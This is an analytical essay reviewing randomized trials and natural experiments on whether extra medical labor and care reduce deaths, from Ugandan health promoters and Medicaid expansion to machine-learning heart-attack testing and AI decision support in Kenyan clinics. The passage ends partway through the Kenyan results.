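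After three years, deaths among children under five were 27 percent lower than in the other villages, where about 19 children died per 1,000 child-years (a child-year is one child observed for one year). Deaths in the first month of life fell by 28 percent. The researchers estimated the cost at around $4,000 per death averted, or $68 per year of life saved.

The average village was less than two kilometers from a health center, so long journeys can't have been the main problem. The promoters didn't have much medical knowledge either, and in a survey by the charities that ran the program, they could name only about half of the warning signs of common illnesses. But they went to people's homes, carried the right products and knew when to refer a child. Families in their villages used more bed nets and rehydration salts, received more follow-up visits, and knew more about health. The trial can't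 show how much each of these contributed, or whether the promoters would have worked as hard without the sales income.

The same researchers, with Phyllis Awor, later tested the program at a larger scale. J-PAL's *Scaling Up an Entrepreneurial Model of Community Health Delivery in Uganda* describes a trial in 500 villages that hadn't taken part before, half of them with promoters. Two charities ran the program in different regions. Awor, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Community Health Provision at Scale*, found only small improvements at the halfway point. One charity then made major changes and the other made minor ones. By the end, child deaths had fallen significantly only under the charity that made major changes, where they fell by 28 percent. The changes weren't assigned at random, so the regions may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a program's management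 can matter as much as its design.

A recent trial in northern Togo combined health workers with free care. According to Gavi's *Community-driven care cuts risk of child deaths in Togo*, the program cut the risk of dying before age five by 29 percent for $10 per person per year. Because the program also removed fees, we can't attribute the whole gain to added labor.

### Blood pressure in rural China

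High blood pressure is the clearest case of medical knowledge not reaching the people who need it. The drugs are cheap, but most patients' blood pressure remains uncontrolled. A large Chinese trial, CRHCP, tested whether health workers without a physician's training could control patients' blood pressure. Village doctors followed a simple treatment protocol and offered patients discounted or free drugs.

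*Multifaceted Intensive Blood Pressure Control Model in Older and Younger Individuals*, an analysis of that trial, reports that the program reduced new cardiovascular disease by 25 percent and deaths from all causes by 10 percent among patients aged 60 and over. Younger patients benefited too. The drugs cost about $85 per person over three years.

These are large effects for a treatment that requires no new science. The Chinese program gave a particular health worker the job of getting patients' blood pressure down to a target, while RAND and Oregon made care cheaper and left patients to use it as they saw fit. The weak blood pressure results from RAND and Oregon are therefore poor evidence that blood pressure treatment does little, or that additional skilled work couldn't deliver it.

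### Two places where extra care did little

The Camden Coalition, a group of health care providers in a poor city in New Jersey, became famous for its work with "superutilizers", patients who are often hospitalized. A team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home after discharge, helped them manage their medications, went with them to the doctor and helped them apply for benefits. Cities around the United States copied the program before anyone had tested it in a randomized trial.

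*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of that trial, which had 800 patients. The average patient in the program received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within six months of discharge, 62.3 percent of program patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. Deaths didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

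Admissions among the program's patients fell by 38 percentage points after they enrolled, and admissions in the control group fell by about as much. The Coalition enrolled people during an unusually bad period, and people at their worst tend to improve whatever anyone does. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make almost any program for very sick patients appear to work when there is no control group.

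All this attention may have achieved so little partly because the patients already received a great deal of medical care. All of them had insurance, and they had averaged almost two other hospital stays in the previous six months. Many of their problems also weren't medical, or were only partly so. Of these patients, 94 percent had no job and 44 percent had a diagnosis of substance abuse. The team also depended on other people's work. It reached 59 percent of patients at home within five days, but only 36 percent met the program's goal of seeing a doctor within a week of discharge.

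Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, re-analyzed the data and found fewer readmissions among patients who took a larger part in the program. That is weaker evidence than the original comparison. A patient who keeps appointments is probably better organized, or less ill, than one who doesn't, and it's hard to adjust fully for such differences. (Several of the researchers, including Yang, work for the Coalition.)

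General health checks, by contrast, add skilled work for adults who mostly feel well. The 2019 Cochrane review pooled randomized trials with about 250,000 participants and found that offering checks made practically no difference to the number of deaths. The reviewers suggest that family doctors already identify many high-risk patients during visits for other reasons, and that the people most at risk often don't come for a check. Many of the trials are also decades old, so they are weaker evidence about checks that lead to treatment with modern drugs.

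### Does the pattern hold?

These results suggest that added labor tends to improve health where a cheap, effective treatment exists and patients aren't getting it, but tends to do little where patients already receive plenty of care or where their main problems aren't medical.

One should be suspicious of a rule like this, because anybody can construct one after seeing the results. Several trials fit it badly.

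In Nigeria, where babies were dying of preventable causes, the government added a trained mid-level worker to health centers, but nothing improved. *Fighting Silent Killers* (Agte and Soni, 2024) found that adding a mid-level worker to Indian village clinics did reduce deaths. The study wasn't randomized, but it used the rules for which clinics got a worker to make a fair comparison. A plausible explanation for the different results is that the Nigerian centers already had about five such workers, so one more added little, while the Indian clinics were short of staff. Another difference is that the Indian study looked at adults with treatable conditions, who may need regular attention more than a difficult diagnosis.

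A Tanzanian trial is even more informative, because its program worked at first and then stopped working. *The impact of paid community health worker deployment on child survival* (Kanté, Exavery and colleagues, 2019) compared 50 villages that received paid health workers with 51 that didn't. The workers had nine months of training and earned about $1,350 a year, both far more than the Ugandan promoters. In the first two years, deaths between the ages of one month and five years fell by 15 percent. Then the government replaced the research institute as the supplier of medicines, the workers often ran out of essential drugs, and the benefit disappeared. Over all four years, the trial found no significant effect on deaths of children under five.

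The workers still knew how to treat malaria and diarrhea but often lacked the drugs to do it. The researchers found that villages with shortages did worse, but supervision passed to local authorities at the same time, so the shortages may not have been the only problem. They also can't explain why the program never reduced deaths in the first month of life, because it hadn't done so even before the shortages began.

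An earlier Chinese trial, in 120 villages, fits the rule least well. Researchers trained village doctors in half the villages to find people at high risk of heart disease and treat them, mainly for high blood pressure. *Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals* reports that the doctors treated 5,654 people for 15 months on average, and that the share with controlled blood pressure rose from 22 to 73 percent. But in a random sample of older people from all 120 villages, average systolic pressure (the first number in a reading) was no different in villages with the program than in those without it.

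Both findings can be true, because the doctors treated about 94 people per village and an average over everyone dilutes improvements in a limited group. But the rise from 22 to 73 percent is a before-and-after figure, like Camden's 38-point fall. People whose blood pressure is very high on the day a doctor selects them will usually have a lower reading later, even without treatment, so some of the apparent success was probably regression to the mean. The trial is therefore real evidence against the rule. The CRHCP results are stronger evidence, because they come from a randomized comparison of heart disease and deaths, but they don't show that every program with trained village doctors will work.

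Community health workers have a weaker record overall than the Ugandan trial alone suggests. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues list two small, closely managed studies in which home visits cut newborn deaths by 36 to 54 percent. Five later trials tested such visits in more ordinary programs and found reductions of 15 percent or less, and four of the five results weren't statistically significant. In Mali, a trial of proactive home visits found no gain in child survival. *Community Health Worker Caseloads, Home Visits, and Child Survival* (Allen 2025) examines whether the number of people each worker had to cover could explain that result.

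There are also exceptions among patients who had just received plenty of care. Finkelstein and colleagues note that in several randomized trials, having staff follow patients home from the hospital cut readmissions substantially. Those patients had simpler needs than Camden's.

The rule still holds in a stricter form. A treatment must exist, patients must be going without it, and the new worker must supply whatever is missing locally. The missing element was judgment in the Nigerian health centers, while the Tanzanian villages at first lacked a worker with drugs and later lacked only the drugs. This version explains more of the trials but is less useful for forecasting, because it requires knowing what a place lacks before sending anyone there.

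### How many deaths could more skilled work prevent?

Kruk and colleagues' estimate of 8.6 million avoidable deaths in poorer countries, around 15 percent of all deaths worldwide in 2016, gives a rough upper limit. They attributed more of these deaths to poor care than to people not using care. Okeke cites their finding that poor quality causes 61 percent of preventable deaths among newborns.

The Nigerian experiment supports this emphasis on quality, since adding a worker of the usual standard had no measurable effect. Deaths among people who don't use care also matter, as the Ugandan trial shows. Child deaths there fell by a quarter when someone visited families at home, even though the families lived near health centers.

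The labor bottleneck accounts for only part of the 8.6 million deaths, because the rich countries used as the standard also have better drugs, equipment, roads and hospitals. The Nigerian trial allows a very rough guess at that part, because it changed only the staff. Okeke cites a WHO estimate that known measures could prevent up to two-thirds of newborn deaths. If the doctors prevented 20 percent of deaths in the first week, they prevented about 30 percent of the preventable ones. Applying that proportion to all 8.6 million gives about 2.6 million deaths a year.

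This guess could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. A skilled person can make an unusual difference within hours at a birth, whereas treating cancer or kidney disease may require machines and expensive drugs. On the other hand, one inexperienced doctor for 7,000 people, present on 72 percent of unannounced visits, adds little skilled labor. The calculation also leaves out rich countries. The Camden and health-check experiments suggest that more of the usual attention does less there, though many people in those countries still have untreated high blood pressure.

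### Thinking, hands, drugs and visits

AI can supply cognitive labor cheaply, so its likely effect depends on how much of each successful program was thinking.

In Nigeria, the doctors' knowledge and judgment probably accounted for most of the effect, because they brought no equipment and the clearest differences were in diagnosis, the choice of drugs and knowing when to refer a patient. Okeke estimates that raising the average skill of a center's staff by half a standard deviation would lower first-week deaths by about 0.86 percentage points from a baseline of 3.6 percent. If an AI system could raise the staff's skill by that much, first-week deaths would, by this estimate, fall by about a quarter.

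That estimate assumes the doctors saved lives only through the kind of knowledge the tests measured. They also physically examined patients and delivered babies, and they may have had authority over colleagues that software would lack. Health workers in poor countries often do less than they know how to do, so better advice won't always change what happens to the patient. In the Kenyan trial of AI advice, for example, fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, with or without the AI.

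The Ugandan program required much less thinking. A good chatbot already has more medical knowledge than a promoter with two weeks of training, but it can't carry a bed net to a house or look at a newborn on its second day of life. Mothers may also have trusted the promoter because she lived in their village and depended on them as customers. In one of the older trials that Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues cite, mothers learned to treat malaria themselves, and deaths among children under five fell by 40 percent. That result is more encouraging for AI, because advice by phone might have a similar effect if the family has the drugs.

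In the Chinese trial, the medical reasoning fitted into a protocol that a village doctor could follow. Software could also apply the protocol, remind patients to measure their blood pressure, and decide when to raise the dose. Treatment would still depend on a supply of affordable drugs and on patients willing to take them for years. Regular visits from someone they know may help patients keep taking them.

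Wages are another reason to expect different gains in different places. The average Ugandan promoter earned about $174 a year from her sales. The cost of her thinking can't have kept such programs out of other villages, and making it free would save very little. A lack of reliable supplies, competent managers or money for the rest of the program is a more likely obstacle. Nigerian doctors weren't expensive either, at roughly $200 a month including their government stipend, but there were too few of them. Nigeria has about 0.4 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3 in the United States, and three in four of the health centers surveyed before the experiment had never had one. An AI system can also advise every village at once, which a doctor posted to one village can't do.

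## Comparisons of places, hospitals and insurance rules

Researchers can rarely assign patients at random to an expensive hospital or a cheap one, so they look for situations in which something close to chance decided who got more care. For example, when two neighbors call for help, the dispatcher may send ambulances from companies that favor different hospitals. Economists call these situations natural experiments. They can include millions of people, which gives them more statistical power than the RAND or Oregon experiments had. But because patients were not randomly assigned, researchers have to argue that the groups were alike to begin with.

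These comparisons most often go wrong because sicker people get more care. Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*, note that patients who cost more are more likely to die, even after researchers adjust for recorded illnesses, probably because doctors do more for patients who are sicker than their records show. Better adjustment helps only a little, because even advanced methods explain less than 10 percent of the year-to-year variation in what Medicare, the American public insurance program for people over 65 and the disabled, spends on a patient. Adjustment can also cause the opposite error, making regions where doctors do more look too good, because patients who move there tend to collect more diagnoses and so look sicker on paper.

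Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose twenty teams look for an effect that doesn't exist, each using different states, ages and years. On average, one of them will get a result significant at the 5 percent level, and journals are more likely to publish that one. A single team can also get a false positive by trying many comparisons, as Hanson suspected in the tax-letter study. Natural experiments are especially prone to this because the data already exist, and researchers can look at them before deciding what to compare.

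### Regions that spend more

The best-known evidence that extra care achieves little comes from researchers at Dartmouth, who compared parts of the United States. *End-of-life cohorts from the Dartmouth Institute*, a review of this work, traces it to 1973, when John Wennberg found no significant correlation between medical spending and mortality across 13 areas of Vermont. Later research found that Medicare paid 79 percent more per person in Boston than in New Haven. Boston also had many more hospital beds, but mortality among Medicare patients was no lower there.

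*The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending. Part 2* (Fisher, 2003) extended the comparison to 306 regions and nearly a million patients hospitalized with a hip fracture, colorectal cancer or a heart attack. The study classified each region by how much Medicare spent on people near the end of life, on the assumption that such spending reflects local medical habits more than local differences in illness. Patients in the high-spending regions started out in similar health but received about 60 percent more care.

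Patients in higher-spending regions didn't live longer. Each 10 percent of additional regional spending was associated with a risk of death over five years that was 0.3 percent higher after a hip fracture, 0.7 percent higher after a heart attack and 1.2 percent higher with colorectal cancer. Over a 60 percent gap in spending, the increase in risk compounds to between 1.5 and 6 percent. Low statistical power can't explain these results, so if the study is wrong, the reason must be bias. For hip fractures, the confidence interval rules out even a 0.2 percent fall in mortality for each 10 percent of additional spending.

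Other Dartmouth work concluded that Medicare could spend 20 to 30 percent less without harming patients, and such regional studies were part of Hanson's case for cutting medicine in half. Critics replied that some regions spend more because they pay higher prices. Skinner and Fisher answered that adjusting for prices shrinks the differences only modestly, except in New York City, and that the amount of care explains most of them. But Medicare spending may be a poor guide to medicine in general. *Geographical Variation in Health Spending Across the US* (Cooper, Stiegman and colleagues, 2022) found that regional spending by Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers was only weakly correlated. Only three regions were in the lowest fifth for all three.

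Bias from unrecorded illness is a more serious concern, because it would make useful care look useless. Doyle tried to avoid this bias in an earlier study of tourists who fell ill in Florida. Visitors to similar destinations are probably more alike than residents of different regions, and they have had little influence on how local doctors practice. Tourists who fell ill in higher-spending areas were substantially less likely to die.

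*Place-Based Drivers of Mortality* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2021) makes a similar comparison using people who move. It estimates that moving from a place at the tenth percentile of the ranking to one at the ninetieth adds 1.1 years to life expectancy at age 65. The better places tend to have more and better health care, but also milder climates, less crime and richer residents, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1 years comes from medicine.

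### Which ambulance arrives

Doyle and colleagues' 2015 study has a more convincing design. Where several ambulance companies serve an area, they often take turns answering calls, and each company tends to favor particular hospitals. The hospital a patient reaches therefore depends partly on whose turn it was. The researchers compared Medicare patients from the same zip code who had conditions that can't wait for treatment. They identified these conditions by checking that about two-sevenths of admissions fell on a weekend, the share expected if patients can't choose when to go.

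The sample contained 351,701 patients with an average age of 81, and more than a third of them died within a year. Their recorded health was similar whichever ambulance company came. Going to a hospital that spent one standard deviation more (roughly 25 percent) lowered the chance of dying within a year by 4 percentage points, or about 10 percent. This cost Medicare about $80,000 for each patient who lived at least a year longer.

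The researchers also compared New Yorkers on either side of boundaries between ambulance territories, where neighbors are taken to different hospitals. Elderly patients taken to hospitals that spent one standard deviation more had 9 percent lower mortality. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it less likely that hidden differences between patients explain the result. Among New Yorkers under 65, the estimates also showed lower mortality at higher-spending hospitals but weren't statistically significant.

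These findings don't directly contradict Fisher's, because regional spending includes years of office visits, scans and specialist referrals, while the ambulance study measures what happens when a very ill person goes to one hospital instead of another. One would also expect hospital care to do the most good in emergencies. An earlier version of the study, *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?* (2012), found that more intensive treatment explained much of the benefit, with diminishing returns. So the health production curve still seems to rise for emergency patients, although less steeply as spending grows. Doyle and colleagues add that expensive hospitals might be able to get the same results for less money. Spending could partly be a marker for something else, such as better staff.

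### States that expanded Medicaid

The Affordable Care Act offered states federal money to extend Medicaid to all adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level. Many states accepted in 2014, and others refused. Economists can therefore compare the change in death rates in states that expanded Medicaid with the change in states that didn't. This comparison removes the effect of fixed differences between the states, but it assumes that death rates would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the expansion.

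Miller, Johnson and Wherry made this comparison for low-income adults approaching 65. In a summary published by UC Davis, they report that expansion lowered annual mortality by 0.132 percentage points. The effect grew over time and came mainly from fewer deaths due to disease, as one would expect if medical care were responsible.

Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, used a much larger sample. They linked census, tax and death records for 37 million low-income adults who were aged 19 to 59 in 2010 and had no recorded disability. Expansion raised the share enrolled in Medicaid by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 4.4 percent. If only the new enrollees benefited, their risk of death must have fallen by

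2.5 / 0.12 ≈ 21 percent.

That effect is large, but smaller than earlier studies had suggested. Wyse and Meyer report that their estimate lies toward the low end of the earlier confidence intervals, including the one from the tax-letter experiment, and that their own interval excludes the large central estimates of key earlier studies. One would expect this pattern if the earlier studies had found a real effect but overestimated it by chance.

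To guard against selective reporting, Wyse and Meyer published their analysis plan in advance, which economists almost never do for natural experiments, but they then departed from it. According to City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, the plan's main sample was all low-income adults, including disabled people. In that sample, mortality fell less, and the fall was significant only at about the 10 percent level. Wyse and Meyer replied that they were new to such plans and had quickly realized that disabled people in their data already had public insurance, so the expansion couldn't have given it to them.

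Their reason is good, and they would probably have excluded this group from the start if they had thought of it. Mortality also didn't fall measurably among people with higher incomes in the same states, who gained little coverage, and this supports their result. But the change weakens the protection the plan was supposed to provide, and the low end of the interval is already close to zero. The study is good evidence that Medicaid saves lives, but weaker evidence that it cuts new enrollees' risk of death by as much as a fifth.

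The expansions cost about $179,000 per year of life saved, which is below common estimates of what Americans will pay for an additional year. Wyse and Meyer also estimate that enrolling every uninsured American would close only 5 to 20 percent of the mortality gap between the richest and poorest fifths of the population, so most of that gap must have other causes.

### Patients who run out of drug coverage

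Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, studied what happens when patients suddenly have to pay more for drugs. Medicare's drug plans once had a gap in coverage. In 2008, after a small deductible, patients paid 25 percent of the price until their drugs had cost $2,510 in total that year, then the full price until spending reached a much higher limit. People joined in the month they turned 65, but the $2,510 limit was the same regardless of the month. Someone who joined in February could therefore use about $228 worth of drugs a month before reaching the gap, compared with about $628 for someone who joined in September.

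Birth month therefore worked much like a lottery. Among people with fairly high drug spending, those who joined early were more likely to reach the gap by December and stop taking some of their drugs. Each $100 reduction in the monthly budget raised monthly mortality by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9 percent. In other words, deaths rose from about 12 to between 13 and 14 a month for every 10,000 people. (The 2021 version gives a much larger figure, 32.7 percent, but that is the effect of raising the price by about a third.)

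Chandra and colleagues checked the result in several ways. Among people with low drug spending, who never came near the gap, mortality was unrelated to the month they joined. The few people with very high spending got through the gap sooner if they joined early, so they paid less in December, and for them the effect reversed. The researchers also repeated the analysis in 541 comparisons where the rule couldn't have mattered, such as among 66-year-olds, and only 14 produced an effect as large. It's hard to think of a hidden difference between people born in different months that would explain all of these results.

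The patients who most needed their heart drugs, those at the highest predicted risk of heart attack and stroke, cut back on them four times as much as those at lower risk. The pattern was similar in rich and poor neighborhoods, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. In a survey of patients of Medicare age, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

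The effect is too fast to come only from losing the usual benefits of these drugs, which build up over years. Chandra and colleagues note that stopping some of them suddenly is itself dangerous. In an old trial of the blood pressure drug propranolol, 10 of 20 patients had serious heart problems, all while taking a placebo in place of the drug. The study therefore doesn't show how much good it would do to start more people on these drugs, but it does show that patients can be very bad at judging which care to give up. Chandra and colleagues estimate that preventing these interruptions would cost $11,321 per year of life saved.

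### Tests for the wrong patients

By these estimates, saving a year of life costs about sixteen times as much through Medicaid expansion as through uninterrupted drug treatment. When the benefit per dollar varies this much, extra care may do little if doctors give it to the wrong patients, even though others badly need it.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for such mistakes in how doctors test for heart attacks. A new blockage in the arteries of the heart can kill within hours, but once doctors find it, they can often open it with a small tube called a stent. The definitive test is invasive, costs tens of thousands of dollars, and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Doctors can do a cheaper stress test first, but it takes time. They have to decide whom to test, because the symptoms overlap with those of acid reflux and strained muscles.

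The researchers obtained records of 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital. They trained a machine learning model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. They applied the model to patients whose records they hadn't used in training. When it disagreed with a doctor, they checked what later happened to the patient rather than assuming the model was right.

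Doctors tested many people who had little chance of benefiting. Tests cost an average of about $90,000 per year of life saved, which most health economists would consider acceptable. But the figure was about $46,000 for the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk and over $1.3 million for the fifth with the lowest. About 62 percent of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

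Doctors also missed high-risk patients, testing only 38 percent of those in the highest risk group. Among the untested patients the model ranked as most at risk, 15.6 percent had a serious heart problem or died within thirty days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2 percent.

The doctors might have had good reasons not to test these patients, for example if some were too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack will normally order an electrocardiogram (ECG) even for a frail patient, because it is a cheap and harmless recording of the heart's electrical activity. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who hadn't even had an ECG. Of these, 4.3 percent had a serious heart problem or died within thirty days, still twice the threshold, which suggests that their doctors hadn't noticed the danger.

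Staff on some emergency room shifts also order more tests than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck. Among patients with high predicted risk, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower in the highest-testing shifts than in the lowest, a fall of roughly a third. Across all patients, those who arrived during high-testing shifts had no significantly better health over the next year, so the average alone would suggest that the hospital was on the flat part of the curve.

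An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with vague symptoms. Of these, 100 are at high risk, and 20 percent of them have a blockage. The other 900 are at low risk, and 0.5 percent of them have one. Testing finds every blockage, and treating five blockages saves one life. So 100 tests save 4 lives among high-risk patients and 0.1 among low-risk patients.

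The doctors recognize 40 of the high-risk patients and test them. The other 60 complain of nausea or tiredness, and the doctors send them home. The doctors also test 160 low-risk patients who have chest pain. If the hospital pays for 100 more tests, the doctors will use them on more low-risk patients with chest pain, because they don't know they have missed anyone.

| | High-risk patients tested | Low-risk patients tested | Total tests | Lives saved |
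|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 160 | 200 | 1.76 |
| 100 extra tests | 40 | 260 | 300 | 1.86 |
| Same tests, better chosen | 100 | 100 | 200 | 4.10 |

Increasing the number of tests by 50% saves a tenth of a life, an effect too small for any study of a few hospitals to detect. Moving 60 of the existing tests to the patients the doctors missed saves more than two lives.

The numbers from the real hospital are less certain, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. In one example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9 percent of the riskiest patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8 percent. If those extra tests alone lowered mortality by 2.5 points, about four in five of them must have saved a life, which is not believable. Another of the researchers' estimates implies larger differences between shifts, which lowers the figure to one in six or fewer.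 Even that seems high, since they assume treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by only a quarter. Shifts that test more may also do other things better, such as giving blood thinners sooner.

The problem extends beyond one hospital. In national Medicare records, Mullainathan and Obermeyer classified 53 percent of tests as low-value and estimated that the number of high-risk patients doctors missed was at least 18 percent of the number tested. This evidence is weaker because the records contain less detail and don't show which shift saw each patient.

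### Better judgment without more care

A hospital that tests the wrong people is below the health production curve, so it could improve health through better choices, without more care or new treatments. This is the strongest reason to think AI could bring large gains even if studies are right that more care of the usual kind does almost nothing. Those gains would depend on AI improving decisions about who gets which care.

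Better choices could also save money. In his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) proposes dropping tests for low-risk patients and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients who now go untested. Suppose the hospital dropped the 62 percent of tests that cost too much and added tests for the missed patients. By the lowest estimate of missed patients, the added tests would equal 16 percent of the current number, and the hospital would run a little over half as many tests as it does now. By the highest estimate, it would run about a third more than it does now.

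Across-the-board cuts to care are a poor substitute for targeted ones, as Cutler argued against Hanson. On shifts when doctors test less, they avoid some wasted tests but also miss more high-risk patients. Similarly, higher prices in the RAND experiment reduced useful care as well as wasteful care.

The doctors' mistakes suggest why software might do better. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that the model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted actual blockages used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. These doctors worked at one of the country's leading hospitals, so sending every patient to an excellent doctor wouldn't fully solve the problem. Some of the gain would have to come from judging risk better than good doctors now do.

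It's hard to say how much health is at stake across medicine. Heart attacks are an unusually favorable case, because the treatment works, delay is deadly and the outcome soon becomes clear. *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2024) cites a 2000 report to support the view that poor care may cause over 100,000 unnecessary deaths a year in the United States, which was about one in 25 American deaths at the time. Preventing them all would be a major achievement, but most deaths have other causes.

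### Will anyone act on the prediction?

A better prediction saves lives only if it changes what a doctor or patient does. Dranove and Garthwaite describe decades of attempts to correct doctors' decisions, with mixed results at best. In 1972 Congress set up panels of local doctors to write standards and review their colleagues' work. Few doctors knew about the standards, and the panels had little power to punish anyone. Private insurers later used computer algorithms to decide whether to pay for a treatment. Doctors and patients objected so strongly that by the early 2000s insurers had made these rules advisory.

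Doctors complained that the algorithms left out things doctors knew about their patients, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results partly support this complaint. Their original model implausibly implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would find about ten times as many blockages as the doctors had found. When the researchers added ECG recordings, which doctors had seen but the original model didn't include, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of patients. A hospital that relied on the original model alone would have sent many people for an invasive procedure they didn't need. Combining the model's predictions with what the doctor can see would probably give the best results.

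Some decisions also depend on what the patient wants. Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, distinguish predicting what a treatment will do from knowing how much the patient values each outcome. They doubt that software can learn this from other people's choices, because those people often choose badly too. This problem matters much more for a frail patient deciding whether a few more months of life are worth a major operation than for a 55-year-old with a blocked artery, who almost certainly wants it opened.

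Patients at high risk may also stop taking a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) that their doctor was right to prescribe, because the price has gone up. An accurate prediction wouldn't lower the price, which is a delivery barrier, but a timely warning might persuade some patients to keep paying.

For many of the patients whom doctors missed, the first step in acting on the prediction would be an ECG, which is so cheap and safe that a doctor has little reason to refuse a prompt to order one. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer worked from old records, so the doctors who treated these patients never saw the predictions. Only a trial could show how often doctors would act on them.

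## Trials of AI in clinics and screening programs

Researchers have run many randomized trials in which clinicians saw an AI system's output while treating patients, but few measured deaths. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), the cardiologist Eric Topol counted 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI, none of which had reducing deaths as its main goal. Most used a surrogate endpoint, such as the number of polyps doctors found, in place of the outcome patients care about.

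### AI advice in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical education and a year of supervised practice. In January 2025 Penda gave about half of its clinical officers a program called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green light means the program found no problem, and a yellow light offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

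*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the AI program with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 visits in all. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

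Mistakes were very common in both groups. The program prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100 visits. This was a 12.7 percent reduction, which implies that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without AI. The same calculation implies diagnostic errors in about 35 percent of those visits.

The reviewers judged written records, though, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the gain may come from better notes rather than better care. The largest improvement was in taking and recording the patient's history, where errors fell by 32 percent. Two reviewers reading the same record agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

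Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who had seen a clinician who had AI, 3.8 percent said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients didn't respond.

A second study, designed to measure patient outcomes, began four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of family physicians who didn't know which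 clinical officers had used AI decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with a large benefit or a small harm. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

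### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages slightly favor the control group, but the adjusted estimate favors AI, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. This imbalance arose by chance, because the researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients and there were only 103 clinicians. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the control group's. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2 percent of the AI group's patients and 13 percent of the control group's.

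This can reverse a result. Suppose treatment normally fails for 1 percent of patients at clinic A and 3 percent at clinic B, where people arrive sicker. AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic. Three-quarters of the control group's patients are at clinic A, and three-quarters of the AI group's are at clinic B. The control group's failure rate is then 1.5 percent and the AI group's is about 1.9 percent, so AI looks harmful even though it helped at both clinics.

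The adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing clinicians who work in the same place, so it is the better guide. But Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates for each clinic, so it isn't certain that the AI group had the harder clinics. Their estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

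The trial may also understate the benefit. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned from the alerts. During their study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the other clinicians. If Penda formed new groups for the randomized trial, about half of the control clinicians had just used the program for up to eleven weeks and may have retained some of what they learned.

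### From alert to patient

AI advice improves health only if the advice is right, the clinician follows it, the patient gets the treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome. The Kenyan trial has data on most of these steps.

Expert reviewers looked at 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent.

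Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

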